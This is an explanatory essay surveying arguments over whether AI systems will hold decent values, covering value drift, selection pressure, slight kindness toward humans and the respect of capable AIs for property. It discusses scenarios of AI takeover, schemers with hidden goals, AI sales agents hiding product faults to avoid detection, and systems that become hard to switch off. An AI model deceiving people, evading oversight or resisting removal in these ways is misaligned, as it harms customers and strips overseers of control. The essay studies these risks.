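If she is right, we should expect AI systems like those near the top of the table, which value each good slightly too much or too little. Grace says she can't describe a small error of this kind that would be catastrophic. She asks whether it would really be a disaster if an AI valued satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy.

Grace also thinks of human values as a range rather than a single set. Two people may still disagree after careful reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. A future controlled by an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse for you, on average, than one controlled by other humans. We therefore need to know how close an AI's values must be to ours, but Grace says nobody knows.

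One weakness of the comparison with faces is that a face generator is built to produce typical faces, whereas an optimiser searches for extremes. If a program scores pictures by how much they resemble a face, the highest-scoring of all possible pictures may be a pattern that nobody would recognise as a face. Similarly, an AI that acts like a typical decent person might be safe, while one that searches for whatever scores highest on its learned idea of decency might not be, even if both learned from the same examples.

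Grace doubts that AI systems would be optimisers of that kind. She imagines one that tries to make the supermarket chain Walmart profitable. It forecasts sales and plans strategy, but it doesn't invent a technology for controlling customers' brains, because its training never gave it habits like that. She accepts one serious exception, which is that if training accidentally produced a schemer, its real goals could be almost anything, however good its training examples were.

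*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes two meanings of "optimising for the wrong goal will kill everyone". It might mean that for every wrong goal, some amount of optimisation would be deadly. An AI with a tiny error in its goal could then be safe unless it became far more powerful than anything people will ever build. Or it might mean that a single amount of optimisation would be deadly for every wrong goal, however small the error. To predict disaster, we would have to show that errors as large as those left by training become deadly at the level of power that AI systems will reach. Extremal Goodhart doesn't tell us how large those errors will be or how powerful AI systems will become.

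### Would the same argument condemn humans?

In a September 2025 review on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson complained that the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book "prove way too much". As he reads the book, they argue that a mind's training is a poor guide to what it will want once it is far more powerful, that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us, and that it probably wouldn't be happy, because happy minds are rare. Hanson replies that selection and training will change our descendants too, with or without AI, so by the same reasoning they would be joyless and would kill anyone weaker than themselves. He thinks this is absurd and concludes that at least one of the premises must be false.

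He doubts three of them. He thinks joy is probably common among minds, and a mind's past selection or training tells us something about what it will want later. He also doubts that people can influence AI systems only at the beginning, since there may be a long period in which people see how the systems behave and reward them accordingly.

Readers of a repost of the Overcoming Bias review disagreed about how well we can predict the wants that evolution or training will produce. Falk Lieder thought our taste for ice cream and sucralose was foreseeable. He reasoned that evolution equips animals to recognize useful things by only a few features, so they will mistake new things with the same features for useful ones. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have foreseen poetry, chess or monasteries in this way. Both may be right, because we can expect training to produce some unintended wants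 without knowing which ones.

A reader's comment below the original Overcoming Bias post offers a better defence of the pessimists. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it, but a good engineer can improve the design. On this view, fragility is a reason to fear unguided change in our descendants, but not change guided by people who care about the result.

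This answers Hanson, but it also supports the optimists, because AI developers are trying to guide the change too. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because designers aim for flight. So even if few possible minds have good values, pessimists still need their arguments about training to show that developers can't aim for those values well enough.

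Carlsmith argues that extremal Goodhart could apply to humans too. Two utilitarians who want to maximise pleasure might define it slightly differently, and each might fill the universe with something the other thinks nearly worthless. Someone who followed this reasoning to the end wouldn't trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves tomorrow, because a book they read tonight might change their values.

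Carlsmith rejects that conclusion and thinks a great many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. But pessimists then have to explain why the differences between humans are tolerable and those between humans and AI systems are not. They could say humans would agree on reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient claim that nobody has yet defended. They could also say AI systems will differ from us much more than we differ from one another, which is plausible for a system with arbitrary aims but less so for one that has learned from human writing. Pessimists face the same difficulty with changes in human values over generations.

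Much of the danger in these examples comes from giving one agent complete control. Humans with different values usually live together without trouble, partly because none of them has that kind of control. But Carlsmith doubts that many AI systems would be enough to save us. If the systems were all indifferent to humans and together held nearly all the power, they might bargain with one another and still treat us badly.

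### Would slight kindness be enough?

Christiano has suggested that even an AI with mostly alien aims might care about humans a little, and that this might be enough for humans to survive. He says humans kill cows to get other things they want, but wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He thinks humanity would willingly spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of any weaker creatures that existed.

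An AI that controlled a galaxy could provide for humans with far less than a millionth of its resources. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If the AI controlled 100 billion stars like the Sun and spent a trillionth of their output on humans, they would get more than 200 million times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth now.

But an AI that cares slightly about humans may still spend nothing on them. Suppose it has 100 units of resources and scores one point for each unit it spends on paperclips and 0.01 × h points for spending h units on humans. It will spend nothing on humans, because a unit spent on paperclips always scores 100 times as much. Now suppose it scores 0.01 × √h points for humans instead. The first small amount it spends on humans then adds more points than the same amount spent on paperclips, and it does best by spending 0.000025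 units on humans, or one part in four million. So for slight care to lead to any spending, the AI must also value the first bit of help to humans much more than the millionth.

Sparing humans might also require an AI to give up more at first. An AI that starts out on Earth will need factories and power stations before it can reach other stars, and humans may be in the way. If it is patient, the delay from working around them matters very little compared with what it will eventually control. If it cares much more about the near future, or is racing a rival, even a short delay could outweigh its slight concern for us. A few AIs might also want to harm people, and be willing to give up a little to do so.

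Like Yudkowsky, Soares would welcome a future full of strange minds. But he argues in *Cosmopolitan Values Don't Come Free* (2023) that wanting other minds to have their own kind of fun is a human value, which AI systems will lack unless people manage to give it to them.

In his exchange with Christiano, Soares accepted that current humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in exactly the right way. He doubts that an AI would do it the right way. It might satisfy people's preferences by granting them wishes, and only the most careful people might still be alive and well after using theirs. Human kindness can also do harm. People who adore pugs have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe.

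Soares's objection is strong because slight care could go wrong in the same ways as any other value. An AI with a slight interest in human happiness could keep a few thousand people permanently drugged. Training on human writing probably makes some concern for people more likely than it would be in a mind picked at random, but it doesn't determine what form that concern takes.

The outcome Christiano suggests would also save much less than it may seem to. People now alive might live long, happy lives on Earth while the AI used every other star for purposes humans would find pointless. How much better this would be than extinction depends on how much of the universe one cares about.

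If an AI cared slightly about people, some forms of that care would be easier to get right than others. To make people happy, an AI has to know what happiness is and decide how to produce it. If it only wants them to go on running their own lives, it can mostly leave them alone, as long as it leaves them the Earth and enough sunlight.

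## Would human descendants share our values any better?

Nobody can promise that future humans will share our values, and assuming they will makes a future run by AI systems look much worse by comparison. Value drift is change in a population's values over generations, whether or not anyone would endorse it. Hanson thinks it will make our human descendants very different from us even if nobody ever builds a powerful AI. In his view, people who fear only the AI systems are favouring their own kind.

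He makes this argument in several pieces from 2023, chiefly *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future* and *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Human values have changed greatly over history.
2. Competition between cultures and changing circumstances caused most of the change, and reasoned reflection had only a modest influence.
3. The change will continue without AI, and will probably speed up.
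4. AI systems will start out with many of our values and will face similar laws and incentives, so they won't be much more alien or dangerous than human descendants would be.

He concludes that anyone who fears AI descendants much more than human ones is being partial, much as people are partial to their own race or nation. The argument needs premise 4, because if AI systems were likely to be far worse than any human, fearing them more would not be prejudice.

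### How much have values changed?

Hanson tested his premises in recorded conversations with several people who disagreed with him, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. He told the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that ancient people would fault us for abandoning their gods, talking back to our elders, and putting romance before duty to family. Mowshowitz answered that many of the old attitudes had a practical purpose. People worshipped Apollo to get something in return, and might happily stop once they saw that it was unnecessary. Grace similarly suspected that instrumental values change a lot while core values, such as experiencing happiness, hardly change.

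Hanson replied to her that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He also asked how abstractly we should describe a value. Someone might not mind losing a particular song as long as people still like hip hop, or losing hip hop as long as they still like music, or even losing music as long as they enjoy something equally complex and skilful. He saw no principle for deciding where to stop. This makes premise 1 hard to assess, because popular songs have changed completely since 1900 but people everywhere still make music.

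Hanson's main example of circumstances changing values is farming. Farmers came to value obedience and hierarchy more than foragers had, because those attitudes helped farming societies succeed. That pressure has eased as people have grown richer over the past few centuries. He thinks we now live like farmers at work, where we obey the boss, and more like foragers at home, where we care about art, travel and having a say.

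Hanson expects such changes to come faster. By his figures, the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, compared with about every thousand years a few centuries ago, and culture changes at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy. He thinks the pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, someone who lived another 50 years would see as much change as 2,500 years would bring at today's pace. But it is unclear how much of this acceleration would happen without AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told him that he found it hard to imagine technology advancing for long without leading to intelligent machines. Premise 3 is less convincing if most of the acceleration depends on AI.

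### The charge of othering

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson describes "othering" as "marking out groups to be treated with suspicion, exclusion, hostility, or domination". He points to a set of opinions that tend to go together as evidence that people do this to AI systems. Those who side most strongly with humans expect AI systems to be selfish, deceptive and similar to one another. They also expect human values to change slowly and for good reasons, and they attribute peace among humans to goodwill, whereas Hanson attributes it to law and competition. He thinks this combination of opinions would be puzzling unless partiality toward humans explained it.

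Someone who believes that human nature keeps people within certain bounds, and that machines have no such nature, could reach most of these opinions by ordinary reasoning, without prejudice. Hanson allows that seeing differences can lead to othering, just as othering can lead people to see differences, so the pattern doesn't show that prejudice came first.

His objection to treating AI systems as a single group is stronger. A reader commenting on an essay by Carlsmith argues that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else but don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. Anyone who assumes that AI systems will all side with one another against humans needs to explain why.

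Hanson also argues that AI systems will literally be our descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he uses "gene" to mean anything that codes for behaviour and passes to later generations, including culture. If AI systems inherit our laughter, music and law, they carry our genes in this sense. He compares people who want to stop AI systems to people who would forbid anyone to leave Earth, in case settlers in space one day outnumber those who stayed. Hostility towards those settlers would make no evolutionary sense, he argues, because none exist yet and any future ones would descend from people now on Earth.

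But people needn't want what natural selection favours, as the use of contraception shows. The comparison also assumes that AI systems would carry on what we care about, which is the point in dispute. Mowshowitz told Hanson that he likes space humans, but would be very upset if his grandchildren differed from him in the way he expects AI systems to. He was therefore objecting to the difference in values, whether in humans or AI systems.

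### Why drift could be a reason for more care

In Carlsmith's reconstruction of Hanson's argument, people who worry about AI think AI systems are more likely than future humans to murder people, seize property or overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson rejects both claims and concludes that only partiality explains the extra fear. Carlsmith replies that some differences do justify fear. For example, if Bob, unlike you, enjoys murder, you have good reason to keep your babies away from him. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky and others like him have nothing against minds made of silicon and generally care whether such minds are happy.

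He also thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AI systems will have human-like values because they will fill human roles. Pleaser, the imaginary bank adviser, could fill its role without caring about its customers. Hanson told Grace that children acquire our values by having to act as if they had them, and he expects the same of AI systems. But children start with a wish to belong, which a machine may lack.

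Carlsmith's other reply grants nearly all of Hanson's argument. Suppose that human values would drift until our descendants cared about nothing we could recognise as worthwhile. Anyone who wants the future to be good would then have a reason to take more care over human descendants, and no less reason to take care over AI systems.

Hanson often describes such care as brainwashing or enslaving our descendants. Carlsmith asks us to imagine a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Such care could also leave room for changes that people would endorse on reflection, rather than fixing today's opinions for ever. Carlsmith is still somewhat uncomfortable with controlling what future people value, and thinks Hanson is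 right to draw attention to it.

Hanson's best answer, in *On Evolved Values*, is that we can escape selection only by stopping change or slowing it drastically. This would take a strong government over the whole of civilisation, and would work only until we met other civilisations expanding through space. Such a government could become a tyranny. That is a serious argument against freezing human culture, but a weaker one against taking care over AI systems, because developers already choose what conduct to encourage whenever they train one.

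Those choices might have lasting effects. Hanson himself told Mowshowitz that early accidents can persist, as when a city stays where its founders put it, and that our heritage may survive the same way. Mowshowitz took this as a reason to think hard about what we pass on, which seems right to me.

Hanson has also come to worry about drift himself, and has published an essay called *Beware Cultural Drift*. He discusses it in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235* and says that people who reach old age find their culture has changed "even apparently in its deepest values".

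### What Aristotle would say

We are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix the values of everyone who came after them. Carlsmith points out that this gladness is very weak evidence that we shouldn't try to influence our own successors' values, since almost anyone is glad that the process that made them didn't make someone with different values instead. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we hadn't been more careful.

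He proposes asking whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made our values more Greek. Aristotle believed that some people are slaves by nature. Suppose we explained to him why nobody is, and he came to agree. Preserving slavery forever would then have been a mistake by his own standards.

Either result is a problem for Hanson. If Aristotle would come to accept our values, human values may have changed in a direction that earlier people would endorse, and we have some reason to hope that this will continue among humans. If he would remain horrified, he would have had a good reason, by his own standards, to influence our values, and we may have a similar reason to influence our descendants' values. Premise 2 makes the second result more likely, since Hanson thinks argument had little to do with the change in values. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates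 how horrified the Greeks would be.

Nobody can run the test on Aristotle. Aaronson guessed that Plato would find our world ordinary after a decade in it, but people can get used to things they don't endorse, as prisoners do to their cells. A fair conversation would also have to let Aristotle change our minds, since he might convince us that we neglect our friends or our cities. Even our disagreement with him about slavery may owe a good deal to circumstance, since he wrote that masters would have no need of slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves.

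### Replacement by the next generation

Barnett applies the comparison to utilitarianism, which hardly existed as a school of thought 500 or 1,000 years ago. A utilitarian therefore can't assume that it will still have followers in another 500 years. Some people alive today are utilitarians, but we don't know what future generations will believe. Barnett asks why someone who fears replacement by AI systems because the systems' values are unknown doesn't also fear ordinary generational replacement.

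He was answering a critic who had offered a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible moral outlooks, and humanity holds a random thousand of them, including yours. An AI aligned with humanity gives each of the thousand equal weight, so yours gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds some other number of outlooks, S, also picked at random. The chance that yours is among them is S/1,000,000, and if it is, it gets a share of 1/S. Its expected share is therefore

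(S/1,000,000) × (1/S) = 1/1,000,000

whatever S is. Drawing a new set of values at random costs you 99.9% of your expected influence.

Children learn many of their values from their elders, but small changes add up over generations. If each generation replaced a random 1% of its outlooks, any one of your outlooks would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations (roughly 2,500 years) and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

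Some people say the difference is that AI would bring the change much faster. In his Overcoming Bias review, Hanson replies that he isn't sure why clock time should matter, rather than how much the beings involved experience. Aaronson gave one reason, that an abrupt takeover leaves people much less opportunity to influence whatever replaces them. Each generation can argue with its children if the change takes 2,500 years, but hardly anyone could respond if it took a year.

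Barnett's critic worried less about future human generations than about AI systems because he shares more background with the humans. He asked why anyone becomes a utilitarian. If people do so because the idea is simple, AI systems might well arrive at it too. If they do so because humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, each new human generation will have what it takes to rediscover the idea, but AI systems may not. Barnett thinks AI systems will probably feel pleasure and pain too, but the critic's point about where values come from applies to more than utilitarianism.

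### What human generations have in common

A Viking baby raised in modern Oslo would presumably grow up with modern Norwegian values. This supports Hanson's claim that culture can shape humans in very different ways. But it also illustrates that each generation starts from nearly the same place, since all people get hungry, feel pain and need someone to look after them as children. These common experiences may keep pulling human values back towards the same concerns, in which case the 1% losses wouldn't simply accumulate.

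Cultures have also needed living people to carry them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the 19th century and have almost none now. A culture carried by machines could survive without benefiting humans. According to Robert Wiblin's summary, the computer scientist David Duvenaud warns that such a culture may drift in directions hostile to humans. Duvenaud also thinks liberal democracy arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete, so its values may weaken once states no longer need such citizens.

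AI systems do learn from human writing, which gives them one tie to humanity that other artificial minds might lack. Hanson argues that AI systems will start out on the same path as us, in reply to people who think a human Plato would come to agree with us but an AI wouldn't. The tie to humanity might weaken if developers trained each new system mostly on the output of earlier ones.

Shared biology is a reason to trust descendants who are like us, but not all of our descendants will be. Hanson expects genetic engineering to change people a great deal. He also expects that emulations, which are copies of human brains that run on computers, can be edited directly. After a thousand years of editing, an emulation might be less like us than an AI system trained on our books.

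### What history could settle

If human values drift without limit, peoples who have lived apart for longer should differ more. Under the simplest kind of random drift, the typical difference between two groups' values grows with the square root of the time since they separated, so peoples separated for 50,000 years should differ about ten times as much as peoples separated for 500. If biology limits this drift, the differences should level off. Researchers would need to compare societies with similar technology, because farming or wealth could make two isolated peoples more alike. The results might also depend on whether they compare customs or the more basic concerns behind them.

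Cases where circumstances and arguments favored different values can help show why values change. Historians still argue about whether Britain ended its slave trade in 1807 despite the profits or because they were falling. If the trade was still highly profitable, moral argument probably mattered more than Hanson allows. Some differences in values seem to have little to do with circumstances or arguments. For centuries, vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in southern China, although the two have fairly similar climates and crops.

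Researchers could interview people who have lived under two sets of values, such as migrants or those who grew up before a great social change. They could ask whether these people approve of the new values or have merely got used to them, and whether they would choose them for their children. This is the closest we can come to asking Aristotle what he thinks of modern values. Because the answers would be evidence only about humans, developers could also test whether AI systems drift in the same way. They could train several generations of models, each on the last one's output, and measure how far the models' values change with and without fresh human writing in the training data.

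## Would competition favour AI systems with decent values?

Values can spread without anyone changing their mind, because the people or machines that hold them prosper and others don't. In selection, agents with traits that help them grow or copy themselves come to make up more of a population. Optimists and pessimists about AI both appeal to selection, but they often have different processes in mind.

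One process is selection by customers, in which buyers and employers choose the AI systems they like and developers make more of those. A company that wants an AI bookkeeper will probably pick one that is accurate, honest and pleasant to deal with. The other is selection by growth, in which AI systems or their owners compete for resources and whoever expands fastest ends up with most of them, whether or not people like the winner.

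### What customers can select for

Hanson relies on selection by customers. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he expects AI systems to end up thinking and behaving in broadly human ways, because they will have to fill jobs and other roles that suit people. An AI receptionist that frightened callers would lose the job, just as a human would. Farmers similarly bred from the calmer cattle for thousands of years, and cattle are now much easier to live with than their wild ancestors were.

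Customers can select only for what they notice. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) lists traits that could help an AI system spread. Being useful is one, but looking useful works just as well when customers can't tell the difference. They can tell within seconds whether a computer program runs, but it may take them thirty years to learn whether their pension advice was good.

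Being hard to switch off is another such trait. Suppose an office uses one AI system that it could remove in an afternoon and another that runs the payroll, the door locks and everybody's diary. When money is short, the office will drop the first. Over many such decisions, systems that are hard to remove will become more common, although no customer asked for this and the systems may have no wish to survive.

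Customers may also want a system that is honest with them but dishonest with others. Hendrycks imagines companies replacing the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Suppose an AI sales agent can earn its owner an extra £100,000 by hiding a fault in a product, with a 5% chance that a regulator finds out and imposes a £1 million fine. The expected fine is £50,000, so the owner gains £50,000 on average and can buy more agents of the same kind. If regulators caught more than 10% of such cases, an honest agent would be more profitable. Competition could therefore favour either kind of agent, depending on how well the law works.

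Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Developers later moved to networks that learn for themselves, which can do far more but are much harder to understand. This shift is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will give up decency. The chatbots they have built from these networks mostly behave well in ordinary use, partly because customers want them to.

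### How a small group could take over

Suppose that one group of AI systems holds 1% of the world's resources and that its holdings grow by 5% a year. Everyone else holds 99%, growing by 3% a year. After t years, the ratio of the small group's holdings to everyone else's is

(1 × 1.05ᵗ) / (99 × 1.03ᵗ)

This reaches 1 when t = ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.03), which is about 239 years. Hardly anyone would notice for a long time. The group would have 6.5% of everything after a century, 32% after two centuries and 76% after three. If machines that build more machines raised the growth rates to 50% and 30% a year, the small group would overtake everyone else after about 32 years.

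The calculation assumes that both growth rates stay constant. The group, growing at 5% a year, must increase its holdings about 116,000-fold to overtake the rest. If there were nothing left to expand into after the first century, growth would stop and the group's share would stay at 6.5%.

It also assumes that nobody redistributes wealth, that the two sides never agree to limit growth, and that the majority never copies what the faster group does. A yearly tax of about 1.9% on the small group's wealth would cancel its whole advantage, since 1.05 × 0.981 is 1.03, even if the government spent the money on things that didn't help anyone grow.

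The example doesn't specify what either group values. A charity that invested well could overtake a world of misers in the same way. To predict whether selection by growth would be good or bad, we need to know whether decent values tend to slow an agent's growth.

### Why the winners might be joyless or selfish

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom feared that competition could eliminate much of what humans value. Humans spend a lot of time on art, jokes, dancing and conversation. These habits may have helped our ancestors, for instance by showing possible mates that they were healthy and clever, but machines might have more efficient ways to prove their quality. Bostrom also imagines computer-based minds handing over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules. A mind that kept its all-round human character might lose business to one built entirely from efficient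 modules. At the extreme, an advanced economy could be full of intricate technology but contain nobody who feels anything. Bostrom presents this as a possibility to guard against and doesn't claim to know how likely it is.

Hendrycks goes further and predicts that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's point that natural selection operates whenever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies train them for different purposes, build new versions from old ones, and copy whichever designs do well.

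Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own kind, intentionally or not, often at the expense of others. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs wouldn't last, because lions without it would have more offspring. Hendrycks expects AI systems with weak scruples to outcompete the rest in a similar way, even if some developers build altruistic ones. He thinks this could happen quickly, because a generation of AI systems might last only minutes.

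Heylighen objects that living things have self-serving drives because they must constantly keep themselves alive, whereas a language model produces text for somebody else and has no such drive. That is a fair reason to doubt that today's chatbots are secretly ambitious, but selection can favour a harmful trait even in something without ambitions. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. The fluke gets into the animal without planning to, just as the entrenched payroll system can avoid removal without a plan.

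A more serious weakness is that developers can intervene between one generation of AI systems and the next. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general description of how a trait changes in a population, to show that natural selection doesn't depend on biology. A standard form of it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies each individual leaves, and Δz is the average difference in z between an individual and its copies. A bar and E both mean an average over the population, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The Cov term measures selection, and the E term measures changes during copying.

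Suppose that half of all AI systems are honest (z = 1) and half are dishonest (z = 0), and that each honest system leaves two copies while each dishonest one leaves three. Selection alone would reduce the honest share from 50% to 40% in one generation, and eventually to almost nothing. Now suppose that developers test every new copy and correct a quarter of the dishonest ones. This raises the honest share from 40% to 55%. If this happened in every generation, the share would settle at 75%.

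Dishonesty has a large advantage in this example but doesn't take over, because somebody keeps repairing the copies, which nobody does for lions. Hendrycks would answer that the repairs won't last, since competition tempts companies to skip them, and people will have less influence over new AI systems once older ones are designing them. He may be right, but then his prediction depends on people losing control of the copying, and that doesn't follow from the logic of natural selection alone.

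### Selection for patience

Christiano argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that natural selection doesn't favour selfishness among agents that plan far ahead. An agent that cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever it wants the resources for.

Three hypothetical investors each start with £1 million and earn 5% a year. One wants to pay for as many happy lives as possible in 200 years' time, and another wants to buy as many paperclips as possible on the same date. The third spends 1.9% of her wealth on luxuries every year, so it grows by only 3%. After 200 years, the first two have about £17 billion each, and the third has about £369 million. The altruist and the paperclip maximiser do equally well, and both beat the third investor because they were willing to wait, so selection here favours patience.

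If this is right, concern for one's own comfort over the next few decades will lose influence, because people who have it will spend their money. Yet evolution has filled the world with animals that look after themselves. Christiano says this is because animals don't choose their actions by working backwards from distant goals, so evolution could make them multiply only by giving them direct appetites. Humans can plan further ahead, but they can't reliably pass on their aims to their children. A machine might be able to plan far ahead and also pass on its aims reliably.

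A commenter on Christiano's post objected that machines with stable, far-sighted goals might be less efficient than messier designs and lose to them early on. Christiano replied that a competitor that can't reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it first wins some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. That exception matters because many pessimists about AI fear just such an early victory. Current models also don't much resemble the three investors, since they have several rankings that change with the setting.

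Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that selection needn't remove good values, not that it favours them over bad ones. If AI systems started with strange aims and planned patiently, selection would preserve those aims just as well. Christiano's optimism also relied on a belief about the starting point, that people's preferences about the distant future are mostly altruistic. He guessed that, by his own standards, a future shaped by everyone's long-term preferences would be perhaps 10 times worse than one shaped by his own, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

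However, altruists might only need to keep up with everyone else, not outcompete them. Christiano suspects that altruists would create most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1% of the resources, because self-interested agents have little reason to bring large numbers of happy people into existence.

### Where decent agents can't copy their rivals

In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) examines the strategy-stealing assumption, the assumption that agents with good values can keep up with their rivals by copying any strategy that works for them. For example, a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser could gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally made with them.

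Carlsmith first sets aside competition that harms everyone who takes part. In an arms race, both countries would rather have fewer weapons and spend the savings on something else. Two civilisations racing to settle the galaxies might likewise use up enormous resources to go faster, when both would prefer to go slowly. He is fairly hopeful about such cases, because everyone would gain from an agreement and better technology may make agreements easier to enforce.

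He is more worried about rivals that wouldn't want an agreement. His main example is the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser would rather turn a galaxy into paperclips than burn it to reach the next one 1% faster. A locust would choose the extra speed, and nobody could offer it anything it would prefer.

How much the locusts' extra speed would matter depends on whether they were racing a decent civilisation for the same stars. If the two set off in different directions, being 1% faster would let the locusts cover only about 3% more space in the same time, since volume grows with the cube of distance. If they were racing for the same stars, the locusts would reach all of them first. A decent civilisation could partly copy them by burning as much as it had to at the frontier and keeping the places behind it to live in.

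It also depends on whether the first to arrive can hold on to what they find. One commenter on the talk thinks it about 80% likely that defence has the advantage in space, because attackers would have to use vast resources to cross vast distances, and so estimates that ignoring locusts would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. The commenter also mentions the counterargument that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know the answer and is surprised that so many people tell him they are confident about it.

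Some of the other disadvantages he lists would apply long before anyone reached another galaxy. A decent agent may refuse to lie or steal. It may have fragile humans to protect, and it may stop to consider whether a plan would cause suffering while a less reflective rival goes ahead. These cases seem to me more troubling than the locusts because they don't depend on strange desires. Being decent partly means refusing to do certain profitable things, so a decent agent can't copy every strategy. Christiano's argument works best for agents that care only about final results and will do anything to achieve them, and many people wouldn't call such agents decent.

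Carlsmith admits that choosing the rival from all possible value systems made his argument easier. Real rivals might have scruples or dependants of their own. But he also thinks there is constant pressure toward locust-like values, since an agent that starts to value growth for its own sake may gain a small advantage over one that values it only as a means.

He doubts, though, that the result would be as empty as Bostrom's worst case. Agents that compete to settle the universe would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. He is less hopeful about pleasure, and he thinks a world of unlimited competition could still be very bad.

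### When human customers stop mattering

After the talk, an audience member suggested that AI would develop as products do in a market, where companies succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to people's wants in proportion to how much money those people have.

Suppose that treating people decently costs an AI company 2% of its revenue, and that every human customer will leave if it stops. Stopping would lose the company money if humans provide 60% of its revenue, but save it money if they provide only 1%. So human preferences stop shaping AI systems once the systems trade mainly with one another and spend the proceeds on their own aims.

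The words about aims matter because an AI system can shop for somebody else. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. Carlsmith is sure that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI systems at almost anything, but he thinks human values might still compete if AI systems worked and bought things for people. Selection by customers could then continue even if humans no longer did the shopping. It would weaken if human influence over AI systems gradually declined, or if AI systems came to own much of the world's wealth, for example because people paid them wages as an incentive to behave well.

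AI systems that traded with each other would still have some reason to be honest, since a known cheat loses business. That incentive would protect anyone who had something to sell or could retaliate, but not people with neither goods nor power. Kindness to such people is a large part of what most of us mean by decency.

### Ending the competition

If unrestricted growth would favour agents with bad values, people could try to limit it. Bostrom thought only a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level, could reliably control evolution. A singleton might be a world government, and it could allow some competition while taxing the kinds of agent it wanted to discourage. Carlsmith considers stronger measures, such as a ban on creating locust-like agents and limits on space settlement, reproduction or military power.

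Such measures are much easier to introduce early. When the growth rates are 5% and 3%, the slower majority still holds more than 93% of all resources after a century, and could presumably impose a tax. At 50% and 30%, it has only about three decades to notice the problem, agree on a remedy and enforce it before it becomes the minority. The measures would also have to cover everyone, because even a small group that escaped them could eventually outgrow the rest.

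Carlsmith compares this sort of control to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. A power that can stop dangerous newcomers can also stop better ones, as medieval guilds did, and it may become a tyranny. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson also warns of "rot", in which a civilisation clings to its old values while it slowly declines.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to central control more generally. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* (2025), he told a conference in Edmonton that the arguments for controlling AI and for controlling people are "eerily similar". He prefers decentralised cooperation, in which people or machines with different goals work together because they all benefit, though he concedes that humans are often bad at it. His approach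 could prevent a wasteful race between agents who would all rather slow down, but it offers little protection against an agent that gains nothing by cooperating.

Carlsmith accepts these dangers but still concludes that the best futures would need considerable restraint on competition, at least from agents with locust-like values. A narrower restraint would be less dangerous, and a rule against a few dangerous kinds of agent would leave room for many ways of life. But enforcing even a narrow rule would require an authority that knew what AI systems everywhere were aiming at and could stop any that broke the rule. Customers and rivals could not easily correct an authority with that much power, so a great deal would depend on its values.

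## Why would more capable AIs respect human property?

In a 2009 essay, Hanson defends his preference for law over shared values by asking readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would want one where people valued their skills, sold things they like at low prices and kept crime down. They wouldn't choose it by looking up surveys of its citizens' values. Someone choosing a country to retire to might not care whether people there wanted his skills, but would still care whether they respected his property.

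Hanson compares humans to workers who move abroad during the period when AI systems are not vastly more capable than people. He thinks humans should want these systems to be as capable as possible, provided that they keep the law, because capable partners are worth more to them. Later, when humans have few skills to offer, they will live on what they own, like pensioners. He thinks this could go on for a long time if AI systems use the same law among themselves as they use with humans. Humans would then have a comfortable but not central place in a strange world.

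Hanson's argument allows for humans becoming weak, since a pensioner couldn't defend his savings against his host country's army. But it assumes that the strong would have some reason to keep applying the law to the weak. If the strong are AI systems that don't care about humans, it isn't obvious what that reason would be.

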